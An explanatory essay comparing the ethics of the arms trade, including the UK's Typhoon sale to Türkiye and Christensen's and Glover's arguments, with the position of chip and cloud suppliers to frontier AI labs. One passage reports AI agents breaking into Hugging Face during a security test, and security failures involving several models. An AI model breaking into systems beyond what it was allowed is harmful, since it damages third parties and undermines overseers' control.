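# The ethics of the arms trade as a model for suppliers of AI chips and cloud computing

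## How arms and AI chips are sold, and why the two are compared

The arms trade supplies governments, and sometimes other buyers, with weapons they do not make. An *arms transfer* is any sale, gift or lease of weapons, parts or ammunition across a border. The people who may suffer from a transfer usually have no part in the deal. Philosophers have long debated what the seller owes them, and courts have ruled on parts of the question. States have written some of their answers into law, notably in the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which sets rules for authorising exports of conventional arms. It was adopted in 2013 and took effect in December 2014.

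A similar question now comes up about computers. *Frontier labs*, the companies developing the most capable AI models, need enormous amounts of computing capacity, or *compute*. They get some of it as *accelerators*, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. They rent the rest through a cloud, using machines in another company's data centre over a network. A *compute supplier* is a company that sells accelerators or rents out capacity on them. If a lab's models can hurt outsiders, its suppliers are in something like the position of an arms maker. How similar the positions are depends a good deal on how each kind of sale works.

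### Twenty jets for Türkiye

On 27 October 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, concluded a deal in Ankara for 20 Typhoon fighter jets, worth up to £8 billion. The UK government's *20,000 UK jobs secured as Türkiye buys 20 Typhoon jets* gives 2030 as the date of the first delivery. According to Jennings, in *Türkiye to field Tranche 4+ Eurofighters fitted with ECRS Mk 0 radar*, the aircraft cost £5.4 billion, and training and support cost another £2.6 billion, nearly a third of the total.

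The seller is hard to identify. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, assembles the jets at Warton in Lancashire, but British factories make only 37% of each aircraft. The rest comes from Germany, Italy and Spain, Britain's partners in the Eurofighter consortium, and every partner government had to approve the sale. Germany, at odds with Türkiye over the war in Gaza, objected until July 2025. AFP's *Germany approves Eurofighter jet delivery to Turkey* (2025) reports that the magazine Der Spiegel attributed the reversal to pressure from Starmer. Some 20,000 British jobs depended on the order.

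Even with a signed contract, an exporter needs an *export licence* before the goods can leave the country. This is a government's permission for a particular sale, or class of sales, to a foreign buyer. In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit handles the applications. The most common kind of licence lets one exporter ship a stated quantity of specified items to a named recipient, under the rules in the UK government's *Standard individual export licences (SIELs)*. Any exporter can also use an open general licence after registering, if the goods, destination and purpose fit the published conditions.

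Two days after the signing in Ankara, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, explained to the House of Commons how the government assesses export licences (Parallel Parliament, *UK-Türkiye Typhoon Export Deal*, 2025). Before the business department grants a licence, the Ministry of Defence and other parts of government assess the risk of *diversion*, in which goods pass to an unauthorised user or use, and the risk that the buyer will use the equipment in breach of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Pollard told MPs that officials do not grant the licence where they think there are such risks.

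In 2025 the UK issued 10,416 standard individual export licences and refused 501, about 5% of its decisions, according to the government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The refusal rate may be low because the test is lenient, or because exporters know the test and do not apply when they expect a refusal. The totals do not show which, and they cover civilian goods with possible military uses as well as arms.

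An exporter applying for an individual licence submits an *end-use certificate*, a statement signed by the buyer that names the *end user* (who finally holds the goods) and the *end use* (what they do with them). It usually includes a promise not to pass the goods on. Britain's version is the end-user undertaking. Someone authorised to sign for the buyer completes it, and the UK government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance* requires the exporter to apply for the licence within six months of the signature.

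On 11 March 2026, the UK government added Türkiye to an existing general licence, the *Open General Export Licence Military Goods* (2026), to cover parts for maintaining the country's Typhoons. The licence restricts the goods to use by ten named governments and limits re-export to a list of countries. For Türkiye, final exports under the licence must be for maintenance. The licence doesn't cover complete aircraft, so the jets themselves need some other permission to be exported.

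The seller will remain involved after delivery in 2030. BAE Systems signed a support contract two weeks after the change to the licence. It will supply spares, flight simulators, electronic warfare equipment and training, followed by three years of technical support from the day the jets enter service. BAE Systems' *New contract for training and support to Turkish Typhoon aircraft* (2026) also mentions separate agreements for the Royal Air Force to train ten Turkish instructor pilots and nearly 100 maintenance trainers. The aim is for the Turkish air force to be able to do more and more of this work itself.

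Britain's control over the jets after delivery is therefore indirect, and it weakens as Türkiye learns to manage without British help. The minister can vary or withdraw an export licence at any time. Withdrawing this one would stop parts from moving under it but would not bring back delivered aircraft.

### A frontier lab buys compute

The papers that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public show in unusual detail how a frontier lab gets its compute. The company runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which $2.4 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion went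 on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Most of what a supplier sells to such a lab therefore goes toward developing new models, which matters for the question of what the supplier is helping to bring about.

TPUs, Google's chips, illustrate both ways of buying. Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, develops and supplies them for Google under an agreement described in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom also deals with Anthropic directly. In December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the company had taken a $10 billion order for racks of the latest TPUs, and named Anthropic as the buyer (CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*). Tan described a sale, but the prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026 lists the Broadcom arrangements as leases, with obligations of about $161.2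 billion. Neither side can cancel them except in a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries the Reuters report.

Hardware supplied on these terms still needs a building, a power supply and people to install it. Anthropic has begun to lease its own data centres and work with outside operators, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). The lab or its operator, rather than the chip supplier, would then have physical control of the machines.

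Computing capacity can instead be rented. With ordinary cloud service, the provider owns or controls the chips, runs the data centre and gives the customer access to the machines, so it can end that access without having to recover any hardware. Rental contracts can be very large. In October 2025 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to one million TPUs and well over one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2026 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) put the deal at "tens of billions of dollars". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that by the time of the public filing, Anthropic had committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether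 or not it uses the capacity.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) bases much of its argument on this difference. It argues that after selling a GPU, a company has no control over how the buyer uses it and may not know where it ends up. A cloud provider can check who its customers are, monitor how they use the chips, and stop activity it prohibits. The commentary is about foreign customers, but the technical point also applies to domestic ones.

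The contract determines whether a provider may cut off a customer. The terms made public so far mostly bind the buyer. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, and it can leave its Microsoft commitment only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. An agreement for up to $84.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much looser and can largely be canceled on 90 days' notice. CNA reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of harm to its business if outside compute is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

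This chain differs from the Typhoon sale in two ways. First, a supplier has a financial stake in its customer. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic by Bloomberg's calculation, and Anthropic describes its big cloud providers as investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Second, most of the business happens inside one country. Anthropic has said that the vast majority of the capacity in its 2026 expansion with Google and Broadcom will be in the United States. When an American company supplies an American lab with chips for an American data centre, there is no export for a government to license and no end-use certificate.

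### Two different comparisons

People who compare AI chips to weapons may be making either of two claims, which are easy to confuse.

The better-known claim is that selling advanced chips to a rival state is like selling arms to an adversary. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 accelerators to approved buyers in China, on the condition, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), that the US government receive 25% of the revenue. "I think this is crazy," Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The fuller quotation in TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* ends "and bragging that Boeing made the casings".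 He seems to be mocking the idea that a sale must be good for America if an American company profits from it.

The remark describes the chip loosely, since an H200 is a general-purpose product with many peaceful uses, but the reasoning behind it is common in export control. AI Frontiers argues more soberly that a rival could use the chips to build models for military command, autonomous weapons or cyberattacks, and that the United States would have no say once the chips had left the country. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, has answered that if America makes its chips hard to buy, Chinese suppliers will take the market. Both sides assume that the danger comes from a hostile or at least competing buyer and that the seller's own country would bear it. Export law exists to deal with such buyers, and governments already apply it to chips.

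The other claim is that selling chips to a lawful domestic lab, which nobody calls an enemy, is like selling arms to a legitimate buyer whose use of them may endanger third parties. The lab may build something that harms people who had no say in the purchase, even though it intends no harm.

MPs raised both worries about the Typhoons within a few minutes of each other. John Whittingdale asked whether Türkiye's Russian S-400 air defence system, which had led to the country's removal from the American F-35 fighter programme, might put British technology at risk. He was worried that the sale could help a rival. Richard Foord pointed out that British-made arms had turned up with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan, and asked how sound the export regime was. His concern was for people with no connection to the original sale, and an exporter could keep its technology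 from rivals without protecting those people.

This report is mainly about the second comparison. An interviewer came close to raising it in October 2026, when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He added that he would talk to the company first, and that there was a limit to how far Nvidia would judge other companies' use of a general-purpose technology. Huang did not mention weapons, but arms makers face much the same choice. Amodei, who criticizes the sale in the first comparison, runs one of the customers in the second.

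A lab that obeys the law could still endanger people, because its models might act in ways that their developers did not intend and cannot stop, or because people might use them to do harm. There is already some evidence of the first danger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI security test that July. According to a Hindustan Times headline, Anthropic disclosed in its share filing a month-long pause in training and security failures involving four AI models.

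Huang, a supplier, and Amodei, a customer, disagree about how much larger the harm could get. Amodei has proposed that the whole industry slow down. Huang thinks the present level of concern is unwarranted. He attributes the trouble to the growing pains of young companies and believes people can control the software and deploy it safely, partly by using AI to monitor AI. Both men have a stake in the question, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with the other labs that a slowdown would hold back.

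## Whether it can be right to sell weapons

Some campaigners want to abolish the arms trade. The usual reply is that if people may defend themselves, and a state may defend them, then someone may sell the state the weapons it needs to do so. The Vatican has often criticised the trade, but its 1994 document on the subject treated sales for legitimate defence as permissible, according to The Independent's *Vatican calls for curb on arms trade*.

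### The argument from security

The philosopher James Christensen (2015), in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, works the argument out step by step:

1. Everyone has a right to physical safety, which includes a right that others not assault, torture, rape or kill them.
2. That right puts each state under a duty to protect its citizens.
3. In any realistic circumstances, a state needs weapons to carry out this duty.
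4. Some states cannot make good enough weapons, or enough of them, and have to import.
5. A state can buy only if someone is free to sell, so some sales are permissible.

A pacifist would object that states could protect people by getting rid of weapons everywhere. Christensen answers that no state can realistically bring this about, that some states might keep secret arsenals after agreeing to disarm, and that any state could rearm later. A state could also rely on a stronger country's army, but that country might one day be unable or unwilling to help.

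The point about imports looks too narrow to justify much of the arms trade. For most of the twentieth century, the largest exporters sold mainly to other developed countries, which could presumably have made their own weapons. Christensen extends the argument to these countries, reasoning that if a state may make weapons to protect people, it may also buy them from a more efficient producer and have its own workers do other work.

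Companies may therefore sell weapons to a threatened state. The state needs at least one willing supplier, but no particular company has to be the one. Christensen goes further only where a legitimate state cannot afford the weapons it needs against an unjust attacker and there is no better way to protect its people. The international community may then have a duty to give it the weapons for free. In that case, the population's claim to protection does not depend on its ability to pay, which is true of few other buyers' claims.

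Arms companies profit from other people's aggression, but Christensen points out that firms selling locks and burglar alarms profit from crime in the same way, and nobody proposes to close them down. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a philosophical defence of the weapons industry, even counts the profit motive in the industry's favour, partly because it spares most people from taking part in morally problematic things that need doing. That seems an odd benefit to claim, since the people it spares are the ones who want the weapons.

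The right to safety also limits what anyone may sell, and to whom. Christensen holds that nobody may sell a weapon that nobody may use, such as land mines or nerve gas, which kill indiscriminately. He makes a tentative exception for nuclear weapons, because threatening to use them might be permissible even if using them is not. A state that arms a regime that kills its own people or attacks other countries becomes complicit in the regime's crimes. He concludes that states must refuse such sales and stop their companies from making them, and that the companies must refuse them for the same reasons.

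### When the buyer is an oppressor

Governments still make these sales. In *Responsibilities to Prevent*, a doctoral thesis on exports to conflict zones, Alwishewa (2024) argues that governments routinely put security and commercial interests ahead of human rights. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States sold more arms to regimes that its own State Department criticised, because they were helping it fight terrorists. The defence of this policy is that a state owes protection to its own citizens first.

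Christensen finds four problems with that defence. First, the gain in security has to be real, and arming a regime may lead more people to join the terrorists who oppose it. Second, citizens have a right only to adequate safety, not to the most safety possible. A wealthy mother in a safe neighbourhood who has fitted an alarm and locked the doors does not wrong her child by failing to hire a guard. Third, the government must show that it has no acceptable alternative. The fourth problem, which he considers the most serious, is that a state's duty to protect its citizens extends only to what it can do by permissible means.

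He illustrates this last point with a driver who is late for a friend's wedding but still has no right to run red lights. A defender of the sales could reply that a wedding matters too little, and that a dying passenger would justify running them. Christensen partly agrees. The driver could then take risks that would normally be wrong, but would still have to take reasonable care of other people on the road. And a mother whose child needs a heart transplant has no right to kill a stranger for the heart, even though she would do no more harm than she would prevent.

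He gives the large American weapons sales to Uzbekistan after 2001 as an example of sales on the wrong side of that line. The State Department reported in its 2006 review that torture there was systematic. The weapons gave the security forces tools of coercion and strengthened the government against both dissidents and foreign states that might have intervened. The sales also showed that the United States would cooperate whether or not the regime respected basic rights.

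A better argument for arming a bad government appeals to the safety of the people who live under it. Christensen (2019), in *Arming the Outlaws*, takes this up. He starts from a general presumption against arming *outlaw states*, meaning oppressive or aggressive regimes. But such a state can itself be the victim of wrongful aggression. Its rulers will fight mainly to keep power, and in doing so they may protect their subjects from something worse. The defence has two conditions, which The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified* sets out for general readers:

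- It must be reasonable to expect the weapons to reduce the oppression that people suffer. This can happen when the regime might otherwise fall to an enemy that would treat its people even worse.
- The seller must not expect the sale to turn out worse than some other available course of action.

Through the Lend-Lease programme, for example, the United States armed the Soviet Union, an oppressive regime, during the Second World War. The arms helped the Red Army resist the Nazis, whose rule would have been even more oppressive. But any comparison of weapons with other kinds of help has to include their special dangers. The regime can turn them on its own people or pass them to others, and looters may get them in a crisis. According to The Conversation, arms sales to oppressive regimes are therefore difficult to justify even under the most favourable circumstances.

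The 2019 argument softens the flat prohibition of the earlier paper, but it does not rescue the sales to Uzbekistan. The American case for those was about the safety of Americans, whereas the Soviet citizens whom Lend-Lease helped to protect were in the path of the German army. (Governments also plead that a regime would get its weapons somewhere else, a defence that Christensen (2020), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, treats separately.)

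### What happens after the sale

Weapons may outlast even a good government. Christensen concedes that this problem is especially difficult with legitimate but unstable states, which may need arms most urgently but are also likely to lose those arms to whoever overthrows them. He examines the problem at length in the case of rebels. A country that has sent troops or jets to support a rebellion can bring them home if the rebels start killing civilians, but if it has sent guns, it can only stop sending more. *The Ethics of Arming Rebels* (Pattison 2015) also concludes that arming rebels is permissible only in exceptional cases.

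The best reply is that refusing to sell can also lead to deaths. A government under attack needs weapons now, even if it may fall next year. Because weapons last, suppliers have good reason to prefer help they can end, where such help would be enough. Christensen imagines weapons that a supplier could destroy by remote control, which would make arming a rebel group as easy to stop as sending jets. Renting out computing capacity is already almost as easy to stop.

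Arms races are harder to deal with one sale at a time, because each purchase may look defensive on its own. The Catechism of the Catholic Church warns that an arms race may aggravate the causes of war instead of removing them. Sales may also fail to give the buyer an advantage. Policy@Manchester (2015) argues that if rebels are given weapons, other countries are likely to match them by supplying the government the rebels are fighting.

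A state can answer that if it stops buying arms and its neighbour does not, its people will be in more danger. The Holy See (2006) took this into account when it proposed the principle of sufficiency, under which states may possess only the arms they need for the legitimate protection of their people. The principle allows defensive purchases but forbids stockpiling for prestige or conquest. However, what a state needs depends on what its neighbours have, so two cautious states could both respect the limit and still end up in an arms race.

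A more sweeping objection compares the arms trade with the slave trade, which people once accepted and now abhor. *The arms trade and the slave trade* (1999) asks whether the same could happen with weapons, and argues that even people who accept some use of force must face serious ethical questions about a trade on which their economies depend. Henry Boddington, writing for the Campaign Against Arms Trade while Muammar Gaddafi still ruled Libya, notes that the slave trade was at its most prosperous when the movement to abolish it began. He compares the case for keeping it with modern claims that Britain needs the jobs and revenue from arms exports.

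Brittan (2003), in *Weapons Exports*, disputes those claims on economic grounds. He traces the belief that an ethical policy is unaffordable partly to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work. If he is right, workers who stop making arms can make something else, so protecting their jobs is a weak justification for a sale that is otherwise wrong.

But the comparison with the slave trade cannot show that every arms sale is wrong. Every sale of a slave wronged the person sold, whereas a fighter jet may help deter an invasion throughout its service and never fire at anyone.

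### Just-war criteria for arms sales

If some sales are right and others wrong, officials need a way to tell them apart. Arnett (2016), in *The Role of Ethics in International Arms Transfers*, suggests borrowing the criteria that just-war theorists use for the decision to go to war. Arnett, then a major in the US Air Force, reasons that supplying weapons is an indirect use of force. He would have American officials put these questions about the buyer, in this order:

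- Competent authority: does the government have substantial popular support, control its territory and show at least a minimal commitment to its citizens' wellbeing?
- Just cause: does it want the weapons to preserve peace, respond to aggression or meet a legitimate threat?
- Right intention: what goal do the weapons serve, and does that goal fit American foreign policy?
- Reasonable chance of success: can its forces operate and maintain the weapons, and would the weapons achieve the goal?
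- Last resort: does it look for reasonable non-violent ways to settle disputes, and does it have a legitimate need for these weapons?
- Proportionality: are they the right tool for the job, and would a refusal leave the buyer unacceptably vulnerable?

The last-resort criterion fits arms sales badly, as Arnett acknowledges, because many states buy arms in peacetime. His version in effect tests whether the buyer is peaceable and has a gap in its defences.

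He applied the criteria to three American decisions. Pakistan, which agreed to buy 36 F-16 fighters in 2006, passed. Nigeria, which wanted Cobra attack helicopters from Israel in 2014 to fight the Boko Haram insurgency, failed on competent authority and chance of success, and the United States blocked the transfer. Saudi Arabia failed on competent authority, but the United States had approved its purchase of F-15s, a deal that The Strategy Bridge's *Ethics and Arms Sales* values at $30 billion.

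The results suggest that the criteria leave a great deal to the judgment of the person applying them, which undermines the consistency that was supposed to be the method's main advantage. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had come to power in a coup, and international observers found the 2002 election that confirmed him deeply flawed. Arbitrary arrests, torture and extrajudicial killings persisted. Arnett nevertheless judged that the government passed, citing a 60% approval rating and some legal reforms, and he excused its weak hold on the tribal areas as a colonial legacy. He failed Nigeria's government for similar abuses by its security forces.

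The questions are still useful. Asking them revealed that Nigeria lacked the trained crews to fly and maintain the helicopters, so the sale would have risked abuse for little military gain. But Arnett would let ethics guide a decision only as long as this doesn't work against major national security goals. An official who accepts that exception can approve almost any sale to an important ally, and those are often the sales in dispute.

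### What a frontier lab could claim instead

A frontier lab has no population to defend, so the case for supplying it cannot rest on self-defence. Supplying compute also needs less justification to begin with. Buyers want weapons for their capacity to cause physical harm, as Christensen observes, whereas accelerators have many peaceful uses, and trade in ordinary useful goods needs no appeal to self-defence. A compute supplier needs a stronger justification only because of the danger to outsiders, and the greater the danger, the stronger the justification must be.

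Suppose the lab expects its models to help cure diseases. The patients' interest in staying alive is as weighty as a threatened population's, and the case of the dying passenger shows how much that interest can justify. A supplier could help a lab impose some extra risk on strangers for the sake of the sick, but only if the risk was limited and the lab took proper care. (The transplant is a less exact parallel, because the mother kills deliberately and the lab would do harm by accident.) The supplier therefore has to find out how careful the lab is.

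The patients' claim does not automatically pass to the lab, either, because the patients did not appoint it, whereas a decent government answers to the people it protects. The benefit also has to be likely, as Christensen requires of gains in security, and many things can go wrong between a training run and a treatment. Arnett's test of proportionality raises a further difficulty. In his example, a state that needs better aerial reconnaissance may need a plane with a camera, but not one that can also carry missiles. Similarly, the hope of new medicines would justify only the compute needed to find them, which may be much less than a lab wants for its next general model. If a smaller or more specialised system would find the same cures with less danger, a supplier relying on the medical argument should supply compute for that system instead.

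The medical argument does have one advantage over the case for arming Uzbekistan. Many of the people AI might harm are also people it might cure, so the lab is not simply sacrificing one group for another. But they don't all gain equally, because a healthy person may face the full risk of an accident and never need the treatment.

Economic benefit is usually a weaker reason to sell. Growth can save lives, especially in poor countries, but much of what people gain from it matters less, like arriving at the wedding on time. Nobody has a right to the fastest possible growth, just as the child in the safe neighbourhood has no right to a guard. If the benefit is jobs at the supplier, Brittan's objection applies too.

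The claim that a careful lab must keep up with careless ones is closer to self-defence. The argument is that if the careful lab falls behind, its careless rivals will decide how AI develops. Like the argument for arming an outlaw state, this defends supplying a dangerous buyer to hold off a worse one, so it should meet the same conditions. The supplier must reasonably expect the sale to make people safer, and must have no better option.

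Lend-Lease plausibly met the first condition because the Red Army stood between the Soviet population and the German invaders. Supplying compute to a careful lab doesn't protect people from a careless one in the same way. If the careless lab loses control of a model, the mere existence of a more powerful model at another company won't stop it. The careful lab might help in other ways, such as building defences, winning customers from careless firms or showing regulators what safe practice looks like. Any of these could work, but the lab should explain to its supplier which one it is relying on, because building defences, for example, might take far less compute than matching a rival's largest model.

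Rivals are also likely to buy more in response, which would leave the careful lab no further ahead and speed up the whole industry. The lab can answer, as a state would, that stopping alone would let the others take the lead. This is a serious point, but it has less force for a company, because a state that disarms alone may be conquered, while a lab that falls behind loses business and the public loses whatever protection the lab was providing. The same worry is at least as good a reason for an industry-wide slowdown, which Amodei has proposed, as for a larger order of chips. Any lab can also describe itself as the careful one, so a supplier would need more than the customer's word.

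At most, the two arguments can make it permissible to supply a lab. Neither gives a lab as strong a claim to chips as a threatened population has to weapons. Other countries may owe weapons to people who cannot pay for their own defence, but Nvidia does not seem to owe accelerators to a lab that has run out of money, however careful the lab is and however many patients it hopes to help. The sick may have a claim on society for medical research, but that does not oblige a chip company to supply a particular lab.

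The argument about keeping up is particularly awkward for a supplier whose products go to several competing labs, such as Nvidia, whose accelerators reach both Anthropic and xAI. If the supplier thinks one customer is careless, it could refuse to sell to that customer instead of selling more to the others so that they can keep up. It can reject that option only if the careless lab would get its chips from somebody else.

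## The argument that someone else would sell anyway

In September 2014, police in Hong Kong used tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British firm had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", since many suppliers around the world sold CS gas, a common type of tear gas. "They could buy CS gas from the US," he said. Christensen discusses the case in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, which examines this defence of arms sales.

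The defence is an old one. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, repeats an allegation that Prince Charles used it to justify his appearance at a Dubai arms fair. It is the *replaceability argument*, which Christensen calls the inconsequence argument, and it has four steps:

1. The factual premise: if this seller refuses, another will supply the buyer with equivalent goods.
2. The buyer's victims will therefore be no worse off if this seller goes ahead.
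3. The moral premise: a sale that leaves nobody worse off wrongs nobody.
4. So this seller may sell.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover thought the argument would excuse far too much. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, he observes that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen. Most people would not accept that as an excuse for taking the job, but it is harder to say what is wrong with that excuse.

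### What the seller would have to know

Hammond's remark shows only that other countries sold tear gas. To know that a British refusal would have changed nothing, he would also have needed to know how much tear gas the police wanted and when, whether other suppliers had enough in stock, whether their governments might block the sale, and what they charged. Price matters because a buyer who pays less can spend the savings on more weapons.

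Buyers usually choose one supplier over another for a reason, such as quality or price. Christensen therefore thinks officials should presume that arming an oppressive regime will make a difference until they have evidence that it won't. An official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence seems to act wrongly, even if the same goods later turn out to have been available elsewhere.

Britain's later conduct fits badly with Hammond's defence. In July 2015 the government gave a firm an open licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas, CS grenades and other crowd-control equipment. The government keeps no record of the value of sales under such licences, so it could hardly have known that they made no difference. In June 2019, during a new wave of protests, it announced that it would license no more sales of crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong, which would have had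 little point if the source of the gas were immaterial. It left existing licences in force.

### Harm that a rival's sale would not replace

Christensen argues that the British sale could have made the protesters worse off by insulting them, even if Hong Kong would otherwise have bought the same gas elsewhere at the same time and price. He calls this an *expressed harm*. People suffer it when they reasonably conclude from someone's actions that this person gives their interests too little weight, even if they are mistaken. In his example, Carol is friendly with two colleagues suspended for homophobic remarks to a co-worker, Fay. Carol turns down an invitation to Fay's birthday party because she will be on holiday, and Fay takes it as a homophobic snub.

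Christensen calls exporters unconditional if they sell whether or not they expect the sale to make a difference. These exporters really do disregard the victims. A conditional exporter sells only if it expects to make no difference, so it takes some account of the victims. But a protester choking on the gas cannot know the exporter's motives and has little reason to assume the exporter was conditional.

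A defender of the sale could reply that an American sale would have been just as insulting. Christensen answers that exporters also make offers, and any number of countries can offer to fill an order that only one can fill. The British government has invited representatives of Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to DSEI, an arms fair held in London every two years. People whom those governments oppress can take the invitation as an insult, which adds to any insult from other countries' offers rather than replacing it.

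This reply is meant to persuade even consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes and are most likely to find the replaceability argument attractive. Christensen admits that a sale may do enough good to outweigh the insult. He rejects selling in secret to avoid the insult, because the arms trade needs more openness to root out corruption and enforce its rules. Sharing the profits might work better. If Britain had given a sizeable part of the money from tear-gas sales to Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, the protesters might not have felt insulted.

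Christensen shows that a sale can make a difference even if someone else would have made it, but the difference may be small. Someone the police have just gassed may not care much that one more foreign government is indifferent. Christensen's reply is weaker still when the buyer is an AI lab, because the people a lab may endanger are scattered across the world, few of them will hear of a particular order for chips, and the lab means them no harm.

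### Shared harm and clean hands

If Britain and the United States were the only possible suppliers, each could excuse its sales by pointing to the other, and neither would accept responsibility for the gas. Glover illustrates this kind of shared responsibility with a story. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has done no harm, yet the villagers again have nothing to eat. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, which he calls the *principle of divisibility*. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, works out that each bandit's share is still one lunch.

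The principle rebuts a chip company's claim that its order is too small to matter, but not the claim that a rival would fill the same order, which Glover treats as a separate problem. Asking what would happen if every supplier sold to dangerous buyers does not settle that problem. Glover accepts the philosopher David Lyons's objection that a full description of the sale has to include the fact that others would step in, and that the question then gives the same answer as asking about the single sale. A state that ignores what others will do, and disarms because it would be good if every state did so, may be destroyed when the others keep their weapons.

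Glover prefers to look for side effects of refusing. He imagines a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that someone else will take it if he doesn't. If the scientist refuses on principle, he can make such work a little less respectable and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family to support may have too little influence for this to count, but a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, is more like Russell. If it refused to supply a lab on safety grounds, the refusal would be news, and any company that filled the order would have to explain why.

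Other people would refuse to sell whatever the effects. Glover names their principle after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not with his help. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a related view with the case of Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams claimed only that it is not obvious that Jim should accept, not that he must refuse. In Williams's view, Jim would give up part of his integrity if he treated his horror at the killing as merely an unpleasant feeling.

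Glover objects that Jim would be keeping his hands clean while other people suffer for it. Strong moral feelings can also be mistaken, as when an atheist feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning. And the principle assumes that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm, which Glover doubts.

The complaint about clean hands has less force against an arms company, because nineteen more people die if Jim refuses, whereas the company's refusal leaves the victims no worse off if someone else would sell anyway. A variation by Victor Tadros, which Christensen discusses, is closer to the arms trade. The soldier will kill one villager in any case, but will give Jim some jellybeans if Jim does it for him. Tadros thinks Jim would surely be wrong to accept. But Christensen notes that Jim intends the death, while an exporter usually only foresees harm and would be equally satisfied if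 the weapons were destroyed soon after delivery. He still suspects that the exporter exploits the victims by making money from their vulnerability. A funeral director also profits from death, but by easing the mourners' suffering.

A company that sells to a lab is not necessarily exploiting anyone, since it would profit just as much if the lab harmed no one. Its refusal might also leave other people worse off if the rival that took the order asked fewer questions about safety.

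### Whether rivals could replace withheld accelerators

In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that GPUs were in short supply. He said Nvidia fills orders roughly in the order they arrive rather than selling to the highest bidder, though a customer whose data centre isn't ready may have to wait.

In a shortage like this, rivals may have no spare chips to offer. Patel said that Nvidia had promised to buy almost $100 billion of manufacturing, memory and packaging, and asked whether a competitor with a good design could get the parts to build it. Huang replied that making such commitments was one of the things Nvidia could do that others would find hard. He also offered the reassurance that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, but a lab that waited that long for replacements would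 lose a great deal.

The best evidence that someone else would sell anyway is that some labs already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic is one of them, as Patel pointed out, so it could probably replace one supplier more easily than a lab that had built everything around Nvidia. Huang answered that moving a model to different hardware takes a lot of work. A lab that Nvidia turned away might also rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company, unless the refusal covered cloud companies too.

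When chips are scarce, refusing a lab also costs the supplier less, because the next customer in the queue will buy them. The refusal shrinks the lab's share of compute but not the industry's total. That may be enough if the worry is one careless lab, but it doesn't reduce a danger that comes from the industry as a whole.

### Withholding 100,000 chips

If a supplier withheld 100,000 accelerators from a lab, and rivals replaced 80,000 of them with equally good chips a year later, the refusal would have delayed most of the chips by a year and denied the lab the other 20,000.

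The 20,000 missing chips matter more as time passes. The lab loses 80,000 chip-years of computing once because of the delay (a chip-year is one chip running for a year), and another 20,000 every year because of the missing chips. After four years the two losses are equal. Over five years the lab loses 180,000 of the 500,000 chip-years it would have had, or 36%. The loss would be smaller if rivals later replaced the last 20,000 chips, or if the lab learned to make its own.

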